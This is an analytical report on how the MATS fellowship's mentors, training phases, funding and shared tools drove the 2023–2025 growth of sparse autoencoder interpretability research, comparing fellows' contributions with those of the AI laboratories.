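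The cohort's headcount also leaves out some of the spending on Nanda's area. Twenty-four people in his training phase received $4,800 each, about $115,000 in total, and at least 14 of them did not go on to the main programme. Another 15 took part unpaid because MATS lacked the money.

Funders had a more direct say after the main programme, because MATS treated outside funding as an external judgement of the research when deciding which fellows to admit to the extension phase. In the winter cohort, 42 fellows applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for the extension and 30 (71%) received funding. Five others already had grants they could use.

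The Long-Term Future Fund made its decisions separately from MATS, but it was not fully independent of MATS's main funder, Open Philanthropy. EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) says that Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the fund's money in 2022 and that the fund wanted to reduce this dependence. A fellow who did well with both MATS and the fund had passed two reviews, but much of the money for both could have come from Open Philanthropy. The success rate doesn't show whether SAE projects did better or worse than others.

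### How much of each cohort worked on interpretability

Rocket and colleagues report that about one fifth of the summer's final projects involved mechanistic interpretability and one third involved evaluations or demonstrations, which test or display what models can do. By the winter, 37% of talks involved mechanistic interpretability, and interpretability talks of all kinds filled the first day of the symposium.

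The summer figure of 20% is a share of projects and the winter figure of 37% is a share of talks, so they don't establish that the share nearly doubled. Two people who share a project and each give a talk count once by the first method and twice by the second. For example, if ten fellows work in pairs on mechanistic interpretability and ten others work alone on something else, the pairs have 5 of the 15 projects, or a third, but give 10 of the 20 talks, or half. This is a practical concern because Nanda's winter fellows had been admitted in pairs and carried on with their joint projects.

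The summer symposium also left out some fellows' work, and a project could fall into several categories. If the missing projects were mostly in one area, the one-fifth figure would be inaccurate. Organisers fitted the summer talks into one day by running them in two rooms at once, then gave the winter cohort two full days. That difference alone should not have changed the shares, but it is another reason to treat them as descriptions of two events rather than as a trend.

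Even so, the direction is probably right. The gap is large, and MATS, which knew what its fellows were doing, concluded that mechanistic interpretability had been over-represented in the winter. Some of the change may have come from other mentors leaving. Only six of the 15 summer mentors, including Nanda and Sharkey, returned for the winter, and areas that kept their mentors could have become a larger share of the programme without anyone deciding to expand them.

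Neither figure counts SAE projects separately, but the summer figure is a useful baseline because the summer research phase ended on 1 September 2023, a month before Anthropic's paper came out. Interest in mechanistic interpretability was already substantial at MATS by then. The paper could still have changed the choice of projects within that area in the winter, and mentors had a large part in that choice.

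### The decision to rebalance

MATS said that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally change the field's make-up. It estimated that about 500 people worked on technical AI safety, so a cohort of about 60 equalled 12% of them. If mechanistic interpretability's share of fellows matched its 37% share of talks, the ten-week winter programme had about 23 fellows in that area, equal to nearly 5% of the field.

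The sixth question on the Executive's list was meant to prevent this, yet the winter cohort still had more mechanistic interpretability than MATS wanted. MATS noted that the area was very popular with both would-be fellows and would-be mentors. So each mentor may have looked like a good choice, and each had plenty of strong applicants, even though the total was too high. Organisers therefore did not create all of the demand for this work.

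After the winter cohort, MATS said it would reduce the share of mechanistic interpretability in its next programme, both in choosing mentors and in dividing places. It wanted more research on evaluations, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI on work they can't easily check) and control (attempts to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its users). It also expected at least two mentors in technical governance for Summer 2024. It planned an advisory board of senior AI safety researchers to improve mentor selection and make itself more accountable.

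Before the Winter 2024–25 programme, Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's leaders, wrote on its Manifund page that 78 people had applied to be mentors and that a team of expert advisers would select from them. This gave outside advisers a bigger role than in the original plan, in which the board would only inform the Executive's choice. The programme had room for far fewer than 78 mentors, so a shortage of candidates was less likely to lead to a poor choice.

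The appointment of advisers does not show whether mechanistic interpretability's share of projects fell, because senior researchers could have liked the area as much as applicants did. Finding out would require counting later fellows' projects by topic, using the same method as the winter count.

Funders' preferences may have been shifting in the direction MATS had announced. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor's explanation of a grant to another research programme, describes a trend among large AI safety funders away from interpretability. This is one donor's impression, not a count of grants. If it is right, MATS would have had a financial reason to diversify in addition to the reason it gave. Open Philanthropy did not pull back from MATS itself, granting it almost $5.8 million for the sixth and seventh cohorts.

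The programme also grew, which makes it harder to claim that anything was cut back. In its appeal for 2026, MATS said it was supporting 100 fellows twice a year and wanted to expand the summer and winter cohorts to 120 each and add an autumn cohort. It described itself as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving", the name Open Philanthropy adopted in 2025. The cost of an additional place rose from $24,400 for Summer 2024 to $35,000 in MATS's appeal for Summer 2025 and $40,800 in its appeal for 2026.

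About 23 people, or 37% of the cohort, may have worked on mechanistic interpretability in Winter 2023–24. In a cohort of 100, MATS could cut that share to 23% and still train just as many people in the area. Changing the Summer 2024 mentors could not undo the winter choices, because winter fellows were still turning their projects into papers until July 2024, when the next cohort was already under way.

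## How mentors shaped what fellows worked on

Because most winter mentors were probably in place before *Towards Monosemanticity* came out, the paper could affect that cohort's projects mainly through them and the people who applied to them. A mentor could lead a fellow to SAEs in four ways, from the most influence to the least:

- assign an SAE project
- offer a list of projects with some on SAEs
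- teach SAEs before fellows choose their projects
- select applicants who already want to work on SAEs

Assigning SAE projects to fellows supports the creation claim better than selecting fellows who already wanted to work on SAEs. Suppose two mentors each supervise five SAE projects. One assigned them to people who had come to study something else, while the other picked five SAE enthusiasts from the applicants. The papers might look the same, but only the first mentor brought new people to the method.

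In a survey by Rocket and colleagues, about a quarter of the Summer 2023 fellows said they had "total creative control" over their research direction. Another quarter had picked a project from a list or received one from their mentor, and the other half were somewhere in between. About half of the fellows also said that their mentor discussed only the high-level details of their project. Those mentors probably had the most influence on the choice of topic.

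The survey covers all research areas and reveals little about teaching or selection. A fellow could spend a month on a mentor's reading list, choose a project from it, and honestly report total control. This could have happened that summer. MATS offered everyone a common course in June, but about a quarter of fellows attended none of its four discussion groups and only about 15% attended all of them. Rocket and colleagues think attendance was low because many mentors set their own reading and some told their fellows to give the common course lower priority.

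In the winter, mentors again most often shaped a project without dictating it, though some assigned topics or offered a list. Many mentors had hoped that fellows would advance their research agenda, which gave them a reason to steer fellows towards their own interests. Far fewer said afterwards that fellows had advanced it. MATS thought that first-time mentors had expected too much from ten weeks.

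### Neel Nanda's stream

Nanda's stream was the largest in the winter cohort, and SAEs could enter at every step.

| Dates | What happened | How SAEs could enter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October to 10 November 2023 | Applicants spent about ten hours, and at most 16, on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability | An applicant could choose an SAE problem, and Nanda could prefer applicants who did |
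| From 20 November, for about three weeks | 30 trainees attended lectures, watched Nanda do research, brainstormed open problems and read papers | Nanda lectured on SAEs, and a reading group studied *Towards Monosemanticity* |
| Two weeks, to 22 December | Trainees did a research sprint in pairs | A pair could use the method it had just learned |
| 8 January to 15 March 2024 | Ten fellows joined the main programme | The pairs who got in continued their sprint projects |

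Anthropic's paper came out five weeks before Nanda's deadline, so applicants could easily have read it. They could also have read Nanda's response, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, in which he wrote that he was "excited about the potential of SAEs to be useful for mech interp more broadly". Each of his SAEs had taken about 12 hours to train on a single graphics card, but an applicant with ten hours could study the two he had released without training anything.

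In an undated text on MATS's *AI Interpretability* page, where mentors introduce their streams, Nanda also described what he looked for in applicants. He wanted people who shared his "research taste", meaning that they found the same questions exciting. He mentioned this only to be open about how he chose and advised applicants not to optimise for it, though some may have tried. Choosing a fashionable topic would not have been enough, because Nanda also wanted scepticism and preferred a small, rigorous claim to a bold one with weak support.

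He did not require experience in the field. He told applicants they could learn enough to do original work fairly quickly, "especially with me to tell you what to prioritise!" A newcomer who accepted this guidance would have depended heavily on his view of which problems mattered.

The training phase then gave all the trainees a similar grounding. MATS named four papers from the reading groups. Two taught general ways of analysing transformers, and the other two were *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. *Towards Monosemanticity* had come out less than seven weeks before training began. Counting the 14 people who could not advance, more than four times as many people could attend the lectures and reading groups as joined the main programme.

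The sprint gave trainees a practical reason to choose SAEs. If all 30 worked in pairs, there were 15 projects, and the main programme had room for about five. To get in, a pair needed results to show after two weeks. A pair that chose SAEs could start from existing code and apply the method to a part of a model where nobody had tried it.

*Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, by Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski, came out of Nanda's two-week sprint. Anthropic had trained SAEs on an MLP layer, but Kissane and Krzyzanowski used an attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. They joined the outputs of the layer's parallel heads into one vector and trained the SAE on that, which let them see how much each head contributed to a feature. They found sparse, interpretable features in a two-layer model.

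After the two-week sprint, they continued the project in the main programme. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* applies the same method to every layer of a larger model, and the pair wrote that they had not needed to iterate much. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues later wrote a research paper extending the work to models with up to 2 billion parameters. Its co-authors included Nanda and Arthur Conmy, a researcher on Nanda's team at Google DeepMind.

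Another two-week MATS sprint led to *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*. The author trained SAEs on keys and queries, the vectors that an attention head compares to determine which parts of the text to draw on. The author found interpretable features in all the heads studied and could change the model's behaviour predictably by editing those features. Both projects applied the method from the 2023 papers to a new part of the transformer, a task of about the right size for two weeks.

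None of this suggests that Nanda assigned SAE projects. Teaching and selection explain the path from application to paper well enough, but their effects are hard to separate. If most of the successful applicants had already chosen SAE problems for their ten-hour task, the lectures changed little. The training phase probably led them to SAEs if they had worked on other things in November and switched in December. Comparing the trainees' applications with their sprint projects would be the most direct way to check.

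### What fellows said about their choice

Joseph Bloom worked under Nanda and Conmy that winter. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024), he gave two reasons for his interest in SAEs, one of which was that researchers do not have to specify what an SAE should find, so it might still work if their ideas about how models think are wrong.

The other came from his earlier career as a computational biologist. He compared SAEs to DNA sequencing. Knowing an organism's genome does not cure its diseases, but researchers would never have found some treatments without it. He thought some kinds of AI misalignment might likewise be treatable only by people who could see inside the model.

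Both reasons are about the method, and Bloom did not say that a mentor had given him the topic. His account is consistent with having chosen it freely, but researchers writing for their peers usually defend a topic on its merits, whoever first suggested it. Bloom also thanked Nanda and Conmy for their support and feedback on this and other SAE work.

SAEs were still a major topic in Nanda's stream the following summer. MATS's *Adam Karvonen* describes how Karvonen and another fellow, Can Rager, worked on ways to evaluate SAEs. Karvonen had already done independent interpretability research, including a project on a chess-playing language model, but his profile does not mention any earlier work on SAEs.

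Of the 15 posts listed under Nanda's name on the forum LessWrong between 18 July and the end of December 2024, 13 have SAEs in the title. Not all of these posts came from MATS projects, but fellows who joined him in that period had a mentor who was working mostly on SAEs.

His interests later changed. *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, his February 2025 call for applications, listed research areas beginning with models that reason at length before they answer. The following month he announced that his team was giving SAE research a lower priority. If his stream's projects shifted in the same direction afterwards, that would be good evidence that his interests had driven the earlier choices of project.

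### Lee Sharkey's list of examples

Sharkey gave applicants more formal control over their projects. He asked each of them for a project proposal as part of the selection process. In his text for MATS, he wrote that mentorship works best when fellows are driven to pursue their project, which often means they chose it themselves. By default he met them for an hour a week and offered "light steering if necessary and desired".

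He also gave applicants eight example projects. Seven involve dictionary learning or the features it finds:

- finding out what dictionary features mean in audio models
- applying dictionary learning to an image-recognition network
- automating the search for groups of features that work together
- checking that the network uses the features and that they are not merely recoverable from its activations
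- studying how certain kinds of MLP layer transform the features
- training a small transformer whose computation can be written as an exact formula, then explaining each feature's part in it
- asking what a "feature" is, and how the features from dictionary learning relate to the network's own concepts

The eighth is about a way of normalising activations. Sharkey stressed that these were only examples and that he would consider many other projects. But an applicant would have correctly concluded from the list that he was very interested in dictionary learning.

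He liked people who could come up with good research directions and carry them out alone, so an original proposal would help an applicant's chances. But he expected most people to be worse than he was at coming up with directions that would interest him, and he guessed that the two effects cancelled out. If he was right, applicants lost nothing by proposing an original project. Those who were short of ideas could choose from a list made up almost entirely of dictionary learning projects.

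Sharkey probably wrote this text for the Winter 2023–24 applicants. It cites *Towards Monosemanticity* and describes the work of Cunningham and colleagues as a success of the previous MATS round. The 2023 papers also affected fellows indirectly, by changing what Sharkey, an established mentor, would supervise. He wrote that he had mainly wanted to supervise work on improving interpretability methods, but now thought the methods were good enough that he was equally willing to supervise people who applied them, particularly with dictionary learning.

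His influence on fellows also began before Anthropic's paper. He supervised Cunningham and colleagues, who had come together through an interpretability channel run by EleutherAI. One of them writes in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that the group followed a 2022 report by their supervisor's team. So the idea reached Hoagy Cunningham, the MATS fellow in the group, through a mentor's published work rather than *Towards Monosemanticity*. This is the best evidence that MATS could draw people into SAE research without Anthropic's paper, though it concerns only one fellow.

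### SAE projects in other streams

By 2024, fellows were working on SAEs under mentors with other main interests. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the safety organisation FAR AI, wanted his stream to find out how neural networks plan, and SAEs were a tool to be tested along the way. One of the four projects he suggested to applicants was a better way to measure whether SAE features are valid. He listed five projects by his 2024 fellows, and one was a benchmark that tests whether SAEs recover the features a model really uses.

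Conmy became a mentor after being a MATS participant. He told applicants that he worked with SAEs a lot but did not require them to do the same. He wanted original ways to scale up interpretability, or evidence that looking inside models helps with safety problems such as jailbreaks. Former participants such as Conmy came back to teach newcomers the methods they used, so the programme's influence could outlast a cohort.

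Anish Mudide's mentor in Summer 2024 was Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford, whose stream was not devoted to SAEs. According to MATS's *Anish Mudide*, Mudide published a new SAE design, the Switch SAE, which was meant to reduce the compute needed for training. He was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the physicist Max Tegmark advised him. The idea could have come from Mudide, Schroeder de Witt or Tegmark.

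SAEs had been well known for months when Mudide's cohort began that summer. Fellows could by then hear about them without a mentor like Nanda or Sharkey, so the summer projects are weaker evidence of a mentor's influence than the winter ones. The summer cohort was also larger, with about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, which left more room for projects outside the two streams that had taken up SAEs early.

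### Exercises, lists and other fellows

Newcomers could also learn the method from exercises that Callum McDougall had written for the ARENA course. He released them early, on 29 November 2023, nine days into Nanda's training phase and eight weeks after *Towards Monosemanticity*. In *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)* (McDougall, 2023), he said that conversations with Nanda and others in MATS interpretability streams had persuaded him to share the exercises outside the course.

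The release had seven sets of exercises. The first five covered superposition, mostly through the toy networks that Anthropic had studied. In the sixth, learners trained an SAE on one of those networks until it recovered every feature. In the seventh, they examined an SAE trained on a language model and looked for features such as one that activates on an opening bracket in code for the web framework Django and predicts the word "django". McDougall supplied solutions and automatic tests, so people could work through the material without a teacher, either in a web browser or by downloading the exercises from his code repository.

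By October 2024, McDougall had greatly expanded ARENA's exercises for the programme's fourth round and moved most of the SAE material into a second, much larger set. Someone who took ARENA before applying to MATS could therefore arrive already trained in using SAEs. A mentor who admitted that applicant would appear to have selected an SAE enthusiast, even though another philanthropically funded programme had taught the applicant the method.

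Mentors also published lists of problems that anyone could use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* is a browsable version of Nanda's list that lets people filter problems by difficulty, see who is working on each one and find those that need help. Such a list would clearly have helped applicants to his stream, who had to find a small open problem themselves. For a later round, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* again let applicants choose their own problem but also gave them a set of recommended ones.

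Fellows also passed practical knowledge to one another. Training an SAE well involves many small decisions, and in January 2024 much of the advice about them came from private conversations and recent posts. Bloom thanked Ben Wu and Andy Arditi, who were in the same MATS stream, and Anthropic's interpretability team, which kept sharing its advice. Conmy had found that starting with a low learning rate kept more dictionary entries active. Bloom used McDougall's software to display what each feature responded to.

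With this help, Bloom cut his training time from 20 hours to three. The advice does not account for the whole reduction, because he also halved the dictionary from about 50,000 entries to 25,000. He gave some of the credit to an extra training signal, suggested by Anthropic, that is supposed to revive entries that have stopped activating. After he published, a reader found a bug in his version of the signal. Bloom checked and concluded that it had not worked as intended, and that the smaller dictionary explained some of the improvement he had credited to it. The SAEs were still usable.

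Bloom then made it easier for others to get started. He released SAEs for all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, along with his code and suggestions for beginners, such as looking for features that tend to activate together. He also pointed readers to lists of research ideas by Anthropic and by Logan Riggs. Soon afterwards, the developer of Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of language models, added more than 3,000 features from each layer to the site. Fellows in Bloom's cohort organised a Neuronpedia workshop. Apollo Research's interpretability team linked to Bloom's post when it published more than 45 project ideas in July 2024.

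By early 2024, a fellow who chose SAEs could get code, trained dictionaries and help from people in the same office, while one who chose a less popular method would have had to do more alone. Each new SAE project would have added to that advantage, even if no mentor had favoured the method.

### Why fellows stayed with their projects

The extension phase gave fellows a reason to keep their topic. MATS designed the mid-programme research plan with applications to the Long-Term Future Fund in mind, and many fellows reused parts of it when they applied. Thomas Larsen, who helped decide the fund's grants, ran a workshop on how it chose them. At the start of the programme, 69% of fellows were not confident they could write a grant proposal, but by the end 82% felt confident.

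A grant, the mentor's endorsement and a good grade on the research plan all counted towards admission to the extension, and a fellow with a promising SAE project could use the same work to get all three. A fellow who changed topic in March would have had to write a new plan with no results to support it and ask the mentor to endorse an untested idea. A pair in Nanda's stream that settled on SAEs in December could therefore still be working on them when the extension ended on 19 July.

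Of the 42 fellows who applied to the fund, 30 got the money to continue. Without a grant, some would have had to drop their projects in March or finish them in their spare time.

Many fellows also wanted to publish. At the end of the summer programme, 75% saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety, and in the winter the figure was still over 60%. The number of fellows who named this obstacle rose during the summer programme but fell during the winter one. MATS suggested that the winter fellows had concentrated on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction. SAEs suited that approach because a fellow with a working SAE could apply it to another layer or a larger model with a reasonable chance of a new result.

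## How large the surge was and how much of it was fellows' work

By the spring of 2024, fellows had good practical reasons to choose SAE projects and stay with them. How much of the surge they produced depends on whether one counts papers, people, tools and trained dictionaries, or the effort of the large AI laboratories. These measures can give different answers. In May 2024 Anthropic published one paper about dictionaries far beyond any fellow's budget. Joseph Bloom's code for GPT-2 Small got many newcomers started, but a count of papers would leave it out. The number of papers kept rising after Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority in March 2025.

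### Papers

No published count of SAE papers uses the same rule for every year from 2022 to 2026. The closest is *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, in which Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) at the University of Luxembourg selected 138 studies of SAEs in language processing from 194 candidate papers. Added across its eight topics, the paper's yearly counts come to 1 study for 2023, 18 for 2024, 53 for 2025 and 66 for 2026, up to 12 October.

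They warn that this is not a growth curve. They searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards, which partly explains the low figure for 2023. They also date each study by the version they cite. OpenAI's main SAE paper came out in June 2024 but is dated 2025, when a conference published it, and the September 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues is dated 2024. The surge therefore looks later in their figures than it was.

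Two other counts cover all of mechanistic interpretability. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used titles and keywords to label 80,814 papers from five large AI conferences by topic. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports a search of academic databases for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability".

| Year | SAE studies in language processing (Lamsiyah and colleagues) | Mechanistic interpretability papers at five conferences (Khanbayov and Kurban) | Database results for "mechanistic interpretability" (*Unboxing the Black Box*) |
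|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | no figure | no figure | 3 |
| 2023 | 1 | 13 | 9 |
| 2024 | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| 2025 | 53 | 100 | no figure |
| 2026 | 66 (to 12 October) | no figure | no figure |

The number of mechanistic interpretability papers grew nearly eightfold from 2023 to 2025, but the conferences were growing too, from 12,121 accepted papers to 19,800. Mechanistic interpretability's share of accepted papers grew nearly fivefold, from 0.11% to 0.51%. The jump from 2024 to 2025 was not unusual for a fashionable topic. Mechanistic interpretability papers multiplied by 3.7 that year, while papers on reasoning multiplied by 4.6 and papers on retrieval-augmented generation (letting a model look things up before it answers) by 4.4.

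Conference papers also appear after the research is done. ICLR, one of the five conferences, meets in the spring and takes submissions the previous autumn, so some papers in the 2025 column describe work done in 2024.

The bigger problem in measuring fellows' work is that these counts leave out forum posts. Conjecture's December 2022 report was a forum post, and two of the best-known SAE designs by MATS fellows first appeared as posts. A count of formal papers either omits such work or assigns it to the year a conference accepted it.

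### People

*Sparse Coding*, an entry in an online catalogue of AI safety research, estimates that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents work on SAEs and related methods. The entry is undated but lists papers from 2025, so it describes the field after the initial surge. The estimate is also a rough guess. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), a similar catalogue, reports spending only about an hour on each entry and using only public information. Without a comparable estimate for 2022 or 2023, the growth rate is unknown.

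Anthropic (2024) said in an update that its interpretability team had 17 people, 10 of them hired during 2023, and that this was a significant fraction of the jobs in the area. Not everyone on the team worked on SAEs, although the update includes a study of scaling dictionary learning to larger models.

The MATS cohort of Winter 2023–24 may have put roughly eight person-years into mechanistic interpretability, about half of what a team of 17 puts in over a year. About 23 fellows may have worked on the subject, more than Anthropic's team had, but the main program lasted only ten weeks, which comes to about 4.4 person-years of full-time work. If the extension phase had the same mix of topics, about 13 of them stayed on for nearly 16 weeks, which adds another 3.9. The total includes projects that had nothing to do with SAEs.

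People also moved from one group to the other. Anthropic's large SAE paper of May 2024 lists as authors Hoagy Cunningham, the MATS fellow who led the September 2023 paper, and Callum McDougall, who wrote the ARENA exercises. Arthur Conmy took part in MATS before working on SAEs at Google DeepMind. A mid-2024 headcount would put all three under laboratories or independent work, although the fellowships helped train at least two of them.

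### What the laboratories released in 2024

Three companies published large SAE projects between April and August 2024.

| Release | Company and month | Model studied | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated SAEs | Google DeepMind, April | several models with up to 7 billion parameters | a comparison of methods |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Anthropic, May | Claude 3 Sonnet | dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries |
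| TopK SAEs | OpenAI, June | GPT-4 | a dictionary of 16 million entries, trained on 40 billion tokens |
| JumpReLU SAEs | Google DeepMind, July | Gemma 2 9B | a comparison of methods |
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind, August | Gemma 2, in three sizes | more than 400 dictionaries, with up to about 1 million entries each |

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method from the October 2023 paper to a commercial model. Its largest dictionary was roughly 260 times as large as the largest in the earlier paper, which had about 131,000 entries. It was also more than 1,000 times as large as the dictionaries Bloom had trained on GPT-2 Small a few months before, which had about 25,000 entries each. Measured by dictionary size alone, the laboratories did almost all of the work in the surge.

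The other two companies mostly changed how an SAE decides which entries are active. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) dealt with the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty. They had one part of the encoder choose the active entries and another estimate their strengths. Their SAEs needed about half as many active entries for a comparable reconstruction.

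Three months later, much the same team proposed something simpler in *Jumping Ahead* (2024). Each entry gets a learned threshold θ, and the encoder applies

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

In the toy layer with cats, court cases and apostrophes, the apostrophe vector (3, 4) has dot products of 3, 4 and 5 with the three directions. With every threshold at 4.5, the coefficients are 0, 0 and 5, and the reconstruction is exact. An ordinary ReLU with an offset also has a cut-off, but it subtracts the offset from every value that passes.

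In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained their 16-million-entry dictionary with TopK, which keeps only the K largest coefficients. This let them set the sparsity directly.

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet are closed models, so outsiders could read about these giant dictionaries but could not experiment with the models underneath. They could experiment with Gemma 2, for which Gemma Scope (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) publicly released JumpReLU SAEs trained on every layer of the two smaller models and on selected layers of the largest. Newcomers could now start from dictionaries that would have cost them far too much to train themselves.

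Neel Nanda, who led the Google DeepMind team, called SAEs his team's current focus in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk for the safety organisation FAR AI. At a workshop at the end of the year, he described them in *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024) as "a big focus of recent mechanistic interpretability work". He was not a neutral observer, but the list of releases supports his description.

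### What fellows made

Fellows could not compete on size, so they worked on designs that took little compute to test, ways of measuring quality, and parts of the transformer that nobody had tried.

Dictionary quality was hard to measure because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Karvonen, Wright, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, used models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello. The state of the board is known at every move, which gives a list of facts, such as a knight on f3, that a good dictionary might be expected to contain. This test is more realistic than Conjecture's fake vectors because the activations come from a model that learned the game by itself. It still assumes that the model represents the board in roughly the terms people use.

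The same paper introduced a training method, p-annealing. It replaces the L1 norm with a penalty of the form

Σ |cᵢ|ᵖ

where p starts at 1 and falls during training. The toy layer shows why this helps. The wrong code for the apostrophe vector has coefficients of 3 and 4, and the right one has a single coefficient of 5. At p = 1 the penalties are 7 and 5, so the wrong code costs 1.4 times as much. At p = 0.5 they are 3.73 and 2.24, a ratio of about 1.7. As p approaches zero, the penalty simply counts active entries and the ratio approaches 2. Starting at 1 avoids some of the trouble that optimisers have with the harsher penalties. Karvonen and colleagues found that the method did better on the usual measures and on their new ones.

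Anish Mudide's Switch SAE, from the same summer, aimed to reduce the compute SAEs need. It divides one large dictionary among several small SAEs and trains a router to send each vector to just one of them. If 65,536 entries are divided among 16 SAEs, each holds 4,096, so encoding a vector takes 4,096 dot products plus 16 for the router, instead of 65,536. Mudide and colleagues (2024) reported better reconstructions for a given amount of training compute in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*. The drawback is some duplication, since two of the small SAEs may each have to learn the same feature.

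Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, in Nanda's stream that summer, made a small change to OpenAI's TopK design. TopK allows every vector the same number of active entries, K, although some pieces of text are more complicated than others. Their version, BatchTopK, limits only the total across a batch. Suppose K = 1 and a batch has two vectors, one with coefficients of 5 and 4 and the other with 1 and 0.5. TopK keeps the 5 and the 1, while BatchTopK keeps the 5 and the 4. After training, the SAE uses a fixed threshold, so the result for one text does not depend on the rest of the batch. In Lamsiyah and colleagues' summary of the evidence, BatchTopK gives better reconstruction than TopK but has mixed results against JumpReLU, depending on how much each SAE harms the language model's predictions.

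Bussmann, Leask and Nanda followed this in December 2024 with Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. These address absorption, the problem that the LASR Labs team had studied in *A is for Absorption*. Every pig is a mammal, so an ordinary SAE can save an active entry by learning one entry for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs. Anyone who takes the second for a general mammal entry will be misled whenever a pig appears. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each vector several times over, using only its first m entries for several values of m:

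loss = Σₘ ‖**x** − **x̂**ₘ‖² (plus any sparsity term)

The smallest group has no room for a separate pig entry, so its mammal entry must also cover pigs. Noa Nabeshima published a similar design under the same name that month and later co-authored the conference paper with Bussmann, Nanda and Adam Karvonen.

Matryoshka SAEs did well in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with eight measures that grew out of the same MATS work on evaluation. They reconstructed activations slightly less well than several rivals but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Most other designs got worse at separating concepts as their dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 entries, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. Their advantage on one of the separation tests did not carry over to a much smaller language model, though *SAEBench* suggests that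 model may not represent the tested concepts well enough.

The attention-layer SAEs that Kissane and Krzyzanowski began in Nanda's training sprint are certainly fellows' work. It is less clear whether transcoders are. A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input through a sparse hidden layer, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Transcoders make it easier to trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduced the version that SAE researchers took up. Nanda's authorship suggests a connection with his stream, but it doesn't establish that Dunefsky and Chlenski were fellows.

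### Who built the shared tools

SAELens, a software library for training and analysing SAEs, grew out of code that Bloom wrote as a MATS fellow in the winter of 2023–24. Its credited authors are Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin. Chanin, who was also the first author of *A is for Absorption*, came from another fellowship.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits Neuronpedia to Johnny Lin and dates it to 2023. Lin relaunched the site for SAE research in 2024. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* dates the announcement to 25 March, a few weeks after Lin added features from Bloom's dictionaries. A fellow's work gave the site some of its early SAE material, but MATS did not create it.

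The two projects later came together at Decode Research. MATS says a fellow from its Summer 2024 cohort co-founded the organisation, and Karvonen and colleagues list Lin, Tigges and Bloom as working there. Lin also built the website where people can browse SAEBench's results.

Who built these tools is clearer than who paid for them. Bloom wrote the first SAELens code while on a MATS place, so philanthropy paid for at least part of its early development. Open Philanthropy also gave a grant for SAEBench, and the cloud company Lambda gave Karvonen computing time. Neither gift is evidence of who paid for Neuronpedia or for the later work on SAELens.

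The other widely used training library, dictionary_learning, came from Samuel Marks, Karvonen and Aaron Mueller. The SAEBench team used it to train more than 200 SAEs. By 2025, a researcher could download dictionaries from Google DeepMind, train new ones with code written partly by fellows and look at the results on a site that Lin had started on his own. The fellowships' share of this infrastructure can't be given as a percentage, because there is no sensible way to compare the value of a library with that of 400 trained dictionaries.

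### Seven designs, counted three ways

The designs are easier to count, because SAEBench compares seven and the first publication of each lists its authors. A design counts as a fellow's if the first author had joined MATS by the time it came out and the other authors were fellows or their mentor. It counts as joint if the first author had joined MATS but the team included other researchers, and as a laboratory's if a company's staff developed it.

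| Design | First publication | Category | MATS mentor among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Sharkey and colleagues, December 2022 | laboratory (Conjecture) | Sharkey |
| Gated | Rajamanoharan and colleagues, April 2024 | laboratory (Google DeepMind) | Nanda, Conmy |
| TopK | Gao and colleagues, June 2024 | laboratory (OpenAI) | none |
| JumpReLU | Rajamanoharan and colleagues, July 2024 | laboratory (Google DeepMind) | Nanda, Conmy |
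| BatchTopK | Bussmann and colleagues, July 2024 | fellow | Nanda |
| P-annealing | Karvonen and colleagues, July 2024 | joint | none |
| Matryoshka | Bussmann and colleagues, December 2024 | fellow | Nanda |

Four of the seven designs came from laboratories, two came from fellows, and one was joint. The mentor column covers Nanda, Sharkey and Conmy, whose streams or projects have been mentioned most often in connection with SAEs.

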